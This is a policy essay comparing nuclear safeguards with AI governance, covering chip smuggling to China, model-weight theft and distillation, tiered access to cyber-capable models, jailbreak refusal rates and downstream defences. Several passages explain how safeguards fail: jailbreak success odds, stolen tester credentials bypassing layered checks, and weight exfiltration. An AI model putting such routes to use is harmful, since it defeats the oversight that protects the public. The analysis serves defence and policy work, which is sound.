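Recent attackers of nuclear sites have more often been armed forces than the gangs that planners of physical protection usually imagine. In May 2026 three drones flew towards the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. Defenders shot down two, and the third set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter. In June a Russian drone partly destroyed a building at a spent-fuel store near Chornobyl in Ukraine. The Stimson Center lists both attacks, and radiation did not rise above normal levels in either case.

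These attacks risked a release of radiation more than a theft, since power-plant fuel can't be used in a bomb without further processing. But war can also make theft easier, because guards may flee or join the fighting, and inspectors may leave, as they did in Iran.

In Venezuela, the new government let a team remove the fuel within months. Iran has refused such access, and American planners were reported in June to be preparing for the possibility that troops would help secure its uranium under a deal. Where a government will not give up its material and outsiders cannot see how it is guarded, policing and border control are the only layers that other countries can still improve on their own.

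## Comparative studies of nuclear material and AI chips, models and knowledge

Guarding nuclear material at its source is worthwhile because the material is hard to make and nobody can build a bomb without it. Researchers disagree about whether AI depends on anything similar. The most likely candidate is the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large models. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, which has provided some evidence of how well such a control works.

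### Hatz's review of 43 studies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and used nuclear history or theory to make recommendations. She left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth.

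She sorted the works by the problem they address. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude from the Soviet rejection of the American plan that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Others borrow ideas about deterrence and arms races to analyse competition between states. Works on international institutions often consider an "IAEA for AI", though most stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Works on domestic safety rules, which draw on the regulation of nuclear power, are more optimistic.

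Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategy and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of the research, but her selection rules favoured that finding, because they excluded from the 43 any critic who dismissed the analogy without a detailed nuclear case. Several of the reviewed authors also concede that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun. However, a policy that directly copies nuclear controls by restricting an input does need the two technologies' inputs to be alike.

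### Fissile material, chips, weights and hosted access

The three main candidates for control in AI are advanced chips, model weights and hosted access. Advanced chips are the processors in AI data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. Weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model. With hosted access, a company keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send it requests over the internet.

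| Test | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce? | Yes | Partly, and less each year | Only until the first leak | As scarce as the company makes it |
| Physical? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Countable? | Yes, with errors in bulk plants | Yes, by serial number | No | Yes, by account and request |
| Detectable at a distance? | Within metres, and HEU poorly | Only in large data centres | No | Yes, by the company |
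| Necessary for harm? | Yes, for a nuclear explosion | To train a leading model, less so to misuse one | Only to escape the company's controls | No, if another model will do |
| Used up in use? | Yes, in a weapon | No, but chips become outdated | No | No |
| Recoverable after theft? | Yes, if found | Yes, if found | No | Yes, by closing the account |

Chips are scarce because few companies can make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names the Taiwanese company TSMC as the dominant maker of the most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel as the only others in 2023. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. The owner of a model's weights can keep them scarce until someone leaks them, and a company that hosts a model can limit access to whomever it likes.

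A thief has to physically remove chips or uranium, so the owner can notice that they are missing. A model's weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so accounting like a nuclear plant's would show nothing missing.

Each chip has a serial number, but public counts of chips are rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip), or 5 percent, according to its *Changelog*. Chipmakers' sales records are presumably more accurate. A company that hosts a model can count accounts and requests, though one customer may open many accounts.

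AI chips emit no radiation, so radiation detectors at a border cannot find a crate of them. Tens of thousands of chips running together use a lot of electricity and produce heat that infrared sensors can detect from far away, but Ansari points out that power use alone is not enough to tell AI training from climate modelling. Copied model weights give off no heat or other physical signal. Use of a model hosted by a company is the easiest to monitor, because every request passes through the company's computers.

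A bomb depends more on fissile material than AI does on chips. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, but adapting an existing model, known as fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it. An attacker needs a model's weights only to avoid the filters and monitoring that the company applies to its customers, and may not need that particular model.

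If ten groups divide 25 kilograms of uranium-235, each has far too little for a weapon by the IAEA's planning figure, but if they share a file of model weights, each gets the whole model. Chips are in between. Only one group can hold a given chip, but it can use the chip repeatedly, whereas a weapon uses up its uranium. Chips also become uncompetitive as better ones appear, while stolen uranium does not become outdated.

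Police who recover stolen uranium remove the threat it posed. They can also recover chips, but not a model already trained on them and copied elsewhere, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights is gone. A company can close a customer's account immediately, but the customer keeps the answers already received.

The tests leave out one difference, which is that AI agents, unlike uranium, can themselves act without authorisation.

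### The case for treating chips like uranium

On these tests, chips resemble fissile material more closely than weights do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base much of their plan on this resemblance. They fear that the spread of AI systems capable of hacking and virology would make catastrophic attacks easier for rogue actors. Their plan has three layers of protection: governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, companies secure their weights, and developers build safeguards against misuse into the models. They want controls to start with the chips because nobody can recall weights once they have spread.

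In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studies how inspectors check nuclear agreements and what governments could apply to AI. According to Hatz, Baker thinks checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Ansari matches some of those methods to the IAEA's. For example, a register of chips would correspond to material accounting, and monitoring electricity would correspond to environmental sampling.

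*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten checks that could begin within about a year. One of the most promising checks measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. The chip has to sign its answer with its own secret key, or a smuggler could have another machine reply for it. The method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler would divert them.

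Another check is to ask a customer to return a particular chip at short notice. The customer cannot comply if the chip is in another country and there is no time to fetch it. Avellar and Grunewald rate this and the timing method as highly effective, but neither is yet in use for export controls. They rate checks of export documents, which smugglers can forge, as low in effectiveness.

Gathering chips into fewer places would make all of this easier, as it does with nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. Existing chips would still lack the tamper-resistant meters that a strict treaty might require. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, which would then take another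 four years to become widespread. In those five and a half to eight years, other countries may start making advanced chips without them.

### Copying, efficiency and commerce

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs, but argue that the two have no other important similarities. Controls on chips may limit who can build an advanced model, but once a developer releases one openly, little can stop it from spreading, and fine-tuning can cheaply remove its safeguards. By contrast, a country that exports a reactor has to move equipment, fuel and specialists across borders, where other governments are likely to notice.

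Critics also point to gains in the efficiency of AI training. Physics sets the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and better software does not reduce it. But the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers improve their methods. Suppose it drops to a third every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years. A control on large clusters of chips might delay the first dangerous model by years but have almost no effect on later models of the same ability.

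Training could also become harder to detect. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on computers spread across continents. He also cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a model from 2022, could in theory have disguised its training as 58 separate jobs at different providers, each small enough to escape notice. It is still unclear whether such methods can match the largest data centres.

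AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also argues that nuclear controls work as a cartel of suppliers, which needs something that buyers cannot get elsewhere. Restricting chips gives buyers a reason to develop substitutes, and AI companies profit by making their models widely available. Private companies also dominate AI development. According to Klyman and Piliero, they built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

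Klyman and Piliero's other main objection is that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has no sharp line between civil and military use. A system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes the nuclear half of this comparison in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She writes that most proliferation crises were about where the line was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. The disputes over uranium at just under 20 percent enrichment support her. So do civilian reprocessing plants and research reactors that run on HEU, which contradict Klyman and Piliero's description of reprocessing and bomb-grade enrichment as having no peaceful purpose.

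Her reply does not remove the difficulty for AI, where governments can agree on a number but would have to keep changing it. Negotiators chose 20 percent within limits set by physics, since uranium at the enrichment of ordinary power-reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb. The European Union has also negotiated a line, and its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari notes that this figure is fixed, while the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Some researchers want to raise the threshold tenfold, and others warn that much smaller models can be dangerous.

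### Chip smuggling since 2022

The American export controls are the best available test of whether a government can keep chips from a determined buyer, and they have not prevented large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred, as with missing uranium.

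Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Like a gap in a nuclear plant's material accounts, the $3.2 billion discrepancy is a reason to investigate, but differences in how the two countries record goods in transit might explain part of it.

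By a rough calculation, these controls are much leakier than those on nuclear material. Epoch's correction implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which the smuggled chips are around 3 percent. Stanev and Fetter's best estimate of missing nuclear material, 180 kilograms, is about 0.01 percent of world stocks. Both estimates are shaky, but even large errors would not close this roughly 300-fold gap.

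The leaks occur partly because the controls apply to sales and do not verify where the chips end up, as *5G CATS* (2026) explains. Investigators reconstructed the cases it describes from shipping and payment records, months or years later. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian server company. Prosecutors allege that he sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, because exports to those countries did not need licences. One order was for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million. The L.A. Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, and that an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

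In a larger case, people connected with the server maker Super Micro allegedly arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok and had them shipped to China. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, they used a hair dryer to remove the stickers from real servers, then put the stickers on dummies to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

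Nuclear inspectors use random sampling to guard against dummy fuel assemblies, and the same method would work against dummy servers. If a tenth of the servers in a hall were fake, an inspector who tested 30 at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The inspector would have to switch the machines on, since reading the stickers would not expose a fake. A separate check is whether a buyer has enough electricity to run its chips. American officials told reporters that Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to run what it had bought. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow are not a warning sign.

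AI Frontiers rightly cites smuggling as evidence that chips cannot be kept from rivals in the way that plutonium can, but controls can still limit supply. China would probably have bought many more chips without them, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that restrictions on chipmaking machines still make it costly for China to produce its own at scale. The commentary also argues that AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. If so, a leaky control is more useful for chips than for uranium. Halving a rival's supply of chips slows it down, but a terrorist group that gets 25 kilograms of uranium-235 may have enough for a bomb however well states guard the rest.

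The buyers in these cases were mostly companies and, allegedly, the Chinese government, so the cases provide little evidence about terrorists. A small group that wanted to misuse an existing model would need far fewer chips and could probably rent them.

Commercial pressure has had at least as much effect as smuggling. Nvidia lobbied for looser rules, and the Trump administration agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a chip closely related to the H100. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an online forum post, cites a CNAS estimate that the rule would permit the equivalent of 900,000 H200s. Legal sales on that scale would exceed Epoch's middle estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025.

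Enforcement has tightened in other ways. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the government says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. By December 2026 the government had announced that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, exempting some American-based organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Such exceptions can leave gaps. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in South-East Asia.

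### Copied and imitated models

Much less is publicly known about the theft of model weights than about chips, and a secret copy may never be discovered. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five levels of security proposed by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. The lowest protects weights against hobbyists, and the highest is meant to withstand the best state espionage services, which may have more than 1,000 people hacking, recruiting insiders and sabotaging equipment.

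The size of a leading model's weights, which can take up terabytes, gives defenders some help. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy 2 terabytes in about four and a half hours. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the copying would take more than 18 days, giving staff time to notice. Like the wall around a vault, the limit helps only if someone detects the theft in progress. It would not stop an insider who could carry out a disk.

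A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, developers train a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's o1, though OpenAI is a competitor. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model's weights just by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its secrets.

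Customers of a hosted AI model can use its answers to build a partial copy, whereas electricity customers cannot reconstruct a reactor's fuel from the power they buy. Hosted access therefore protects weights less completely than a vault protects uranium. A company can look for customers who send suspiciously large or systematic sets of questions, but a patient customer can spread them over many accounts, much as the Luch engineer took his uranium in small batches.

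## Combining AI access controls with downstream defences

In 2026 AI companies limited who could use their most capable hacking models, while other developers published the weights of models only months behind them. Such limits cannot last long, so their value depends on how well defenders use the time to build downstream defences, which prevent or reduce harm after an attacker has obtained a dangerous capability. For example, a software maker can fix flaws before attackers find them, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order.

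### Tiered access in 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the company's GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September but at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge its choices.

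Other defenders apply through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers: Blue for a broad range of defensive work, and Red for specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission. Security firms in the programme can use the models on a client's behalf but cannot pass them on to the client. Safeguards vary with the work and include identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, logging and human oversight. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws and write exploits (programs that take advantage of them). Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected Red customers.

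In June Anthropic released one underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. Its access programme, Project Glasswing, began in April with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic was adding about 150 more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If a Fable 5 customer asks a risky question about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system can block it and pass it to an older model. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. With the 5.1 versions of both models, Anthropic announced separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which Liu describes in a blog post.

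Refusals work better when the company also monitors the account. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But each attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the account. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

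### What restrictions cost defenders

Defenders need the abilities that these companies withhold. To show that a flaw matters, a security tester often has to write a working exploit, and the request alone doesn't show whether the tester has the owner's permission. Many defenders faced high refusal rates in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions across all customers, but a security tester would trigger them far more often than most customers, who probably never ask about hacking.

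Refusals put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can avoid them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers make this complaint about Daybreak Blue, because attackers can use downloadable open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself.

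Vetting also favours large organisations. The Daybreak partners include Accenture, IBM and Cisco, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not have time to apply. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so the subsidy may also win it customers.

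Customer complaints can lead AI companies to loosen their safeguards. Anthropic promised that Fable 5.1 would bring 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The software may have become better at recognising harmless questions, which would not weaken security, or Anthropic may have raised the threshold for intervening, which would also help some attackers. The number of interventions would fall in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Container ports have a similar incentive when they set their radiation alarms to meet a target rate.

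### How long a restriction lasts

An attacker who is refused access to a company's model can wait for an open model with the same ability. The lag of open models behind closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a restriction can delay an attacker. If open models are four to seven months behind, an ability that a company restricts in April will be available in a freely downloadable model between August and November.

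In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. This estimate favours open models, because Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

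*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

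The lag may not have kept shrinking. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight models*). In a joint British and American evaluation reported by The Decoder, another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at developing exploits. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. A restriction on the hardest kinds of hacking may therefore remain effective for longer than the average lag suggests.

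It may also fail much sooner, because an attacker with a stolen account or a successful jailbreak does not have to wait. Developers of open models can also hold back their own releases. In August Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested its controls and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws but not to install the fixes on most of the world's computers.

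### Three harms compared

What a delay is worth depends on what else an attacker needs.

| | Nuclear weapon | Biological weapon | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits on AI access can delay | Advice on design and planning | Advice on laboratory work | Finding flaws and writing exploits |
| Later physical bottleneck | Fissile material | Partly: made-to-order DNA and laboratory skill | None beyond a computer and a connection |
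| Who could notice an attempt | Plant staff, police, border officers | DNA suppliers, colleagues, police | The AI company if it hosts the model, and the target's own defenders |

Fissile material remains the bottleneck in building a nuclear weapon. Delaying access to a model's advice by a few months adds little security, because the material has to be guarded permanently.

Biology is harder to judge because the bottleneck is only partly physical. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Like controls on fissile material, this screening restricts something an attacker has to obtain. But not every supplier screens, and each company sees only its own orders. Living organisms also multiply, unlike uranium, so a small sample may be all that an attacker needs.

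The other obstacle is practical laboratory skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on written tests of writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether models help beginners do the physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either alone or with AI models, and gave them laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without it.

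In a trial of that size, those percentages amount to about four and five people. Even if ten people with AI had finished and only five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It does not rule out a moderate benefit, and it did not test trained biologists or the stronger models of 2026.

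Unlike a nuclear weapon, a cyberattack requires no scarce material. One long run on the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with a leading closed model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The attacker's main obstacle is software that the target has already repaired, so patching speed matters most.

Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw, the software maker issues a patch at once, and every two months half of the machines still vulnerable install it. If the restriction ends after four months, a quarter of the machines will still be vulnerable. Extending the restriction to seven months would reduce that to about 9 percent, while doubling the speed of updates would reduce it to about 6 percent within the original four months.

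This example understates the risk to defenders because it assumes that attackers learn of the flaw only when the restriction ends. A patch can reveal the flaw earlier, since anyone can compare the new code with the old. Finding a flaw this way used to take scarce expertise. In Anthropic's tests, its restricted Mythos Preview model built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, for which the source code is not public. Anthropic has an interest in such findings because it sells the restricted models, but Epoch's work supports them. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Once a fix is public, defenders may have hours or days to install it, however long the AI company restricts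 its own model.

### Buying time and building resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the first developer to reach a dangerous capability usually pays a great deal for it, after which the cost falls and others follow. She calls the interval before the capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should expect the spread and use the interval to prepare. She does not want permanent restrictions, which would need increasingly intrusive controls as the cost fell. Her argument supports access limits mainly as a way to give defenders a head start.

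In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already too widespread for nonproliferation to work, and that attempting it would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure. They would put most defences where the harm occurs. A request for a model to write a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can examine the sender and the links. These defences also work against attackers who use no AI, or who use a model that nobody controls.

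In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the events of 2026. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, that organisations must now prepare for attackers with AI. "Moot" may be too strong, because in the same period the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

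Firefox provides the best evidence that a head start can help. Its developer, Mozilla, got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But Mozilla has a full-time security team and can send updates directly to Firefox users. Papadatos, director of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change tactics in a week.

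The two positions therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, and which one fits better depends on the system under attack. A few months of restricted access are useful when a software maker can find flaws and update every user within weeks. They do little for a hospital or power station that rarely updates its equipment, which needs backups, separated networks and staff who can keep working when the computers fail. The blogger jyn wants defenders to use the remaining time to fix software across the industry, but considers installing the fixes the hard part. In biology, many defences, such as new vaccines and better ventilation, take years, so a lag of months would be too short, although the lag there may differ from the one AISI measured in hacking.

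### Where the nuclear lessons apply

Governments protect nuclear material by controlling the scarcest input first. The same approach suits biology, where screening every DNA order would be a better use of effort than trying to remove published papers. It also partly supports controls on chips, which resemble uranium more than model weights do. It does not work in cybersecurity, because an attacker with an open model needs no other scarce input. Defenders, however, are short of people to check reports, write patches and install them. Paying for more of that work is probably the closest equivalent to guarding nuclear material.

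Police made most of the known seizures of smuggled nuclear material, which shows the value of investigators. AI companies need investigators too, because an automatic monitor can flag an account, but a person may have to find out whether the customer's company exists. American border officers once let radioactive sources through because they could not check a forged licence. Criminals who sell hacking services have to advertise, which exposes them to undercover police, as it did uranium sellers. But someone who runs an open model at home and attacks a target alone has no buyer to meet, so investigators may have nothing to work on until the attack begins.

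Tighter access controls cannot recall published weights, just as better locks could not recover uranium that left a Russian plant in 1993. Defenders should therefore plan for the models that attackers already have. They have one advantage over police looking for stolen uranium, which is that a hacking model becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. They can run the same open model on their own software first to look for those flaws. This advantage does not extend to biological advice, because software updates do not make that advice obsolete.

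Common-cause failures are easy to find in AI safeguards. A thief who steals an approved tester's password gets past the identity check and reaches a model that refuses less, and the monitoring may treat dangerous requests as normal for that account. OpenAI has added protections against stolen credentials for this reason. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so stealing its weights would defeat both tiers, the refusals and the account monitoring at once. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities as if they were independent would badly underestimate these risks. AI failures also spread further than nuclear ones, because a jailbreak that works for one customer may work for all, while a bribed guard opens only one site. But a company that discovers the jailbreak can block it for every customer of its hosted model, which is much faster than replacing a corrupt guard force.

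The break-in at Y-12 showed that fences and sensors can be in place without protecting a site. Counts of AI safeguards, approved partners and discovered flaws can mislead in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox and produced exploits for 948 in Linux, but concedes that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization". A more useful measure is how many machines remain vulnerable a week or a month after a fix is released. A Polish case comes closer to that measure. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik routers and confirmed that the maker's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Each router remains vulnerable until its owner installs the fixes.

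One advantage of AI safeguards over guards is that testers can attack them often and cheaply. A nuclear site may hold one mock attack a year, with warning, while a tester can try thousands of jailbreaks on a hosted model overnight without endangering anyone. More attempts make the measured failure rate more precise, but only for the kinds of attack that testers thought to include. Outside testers who choose their own methods without telling the company in advance would reduce that weakness. They could also measure how often the safeguards block legitimate defenders, so that a company could not improve its score just by refusing more requests.
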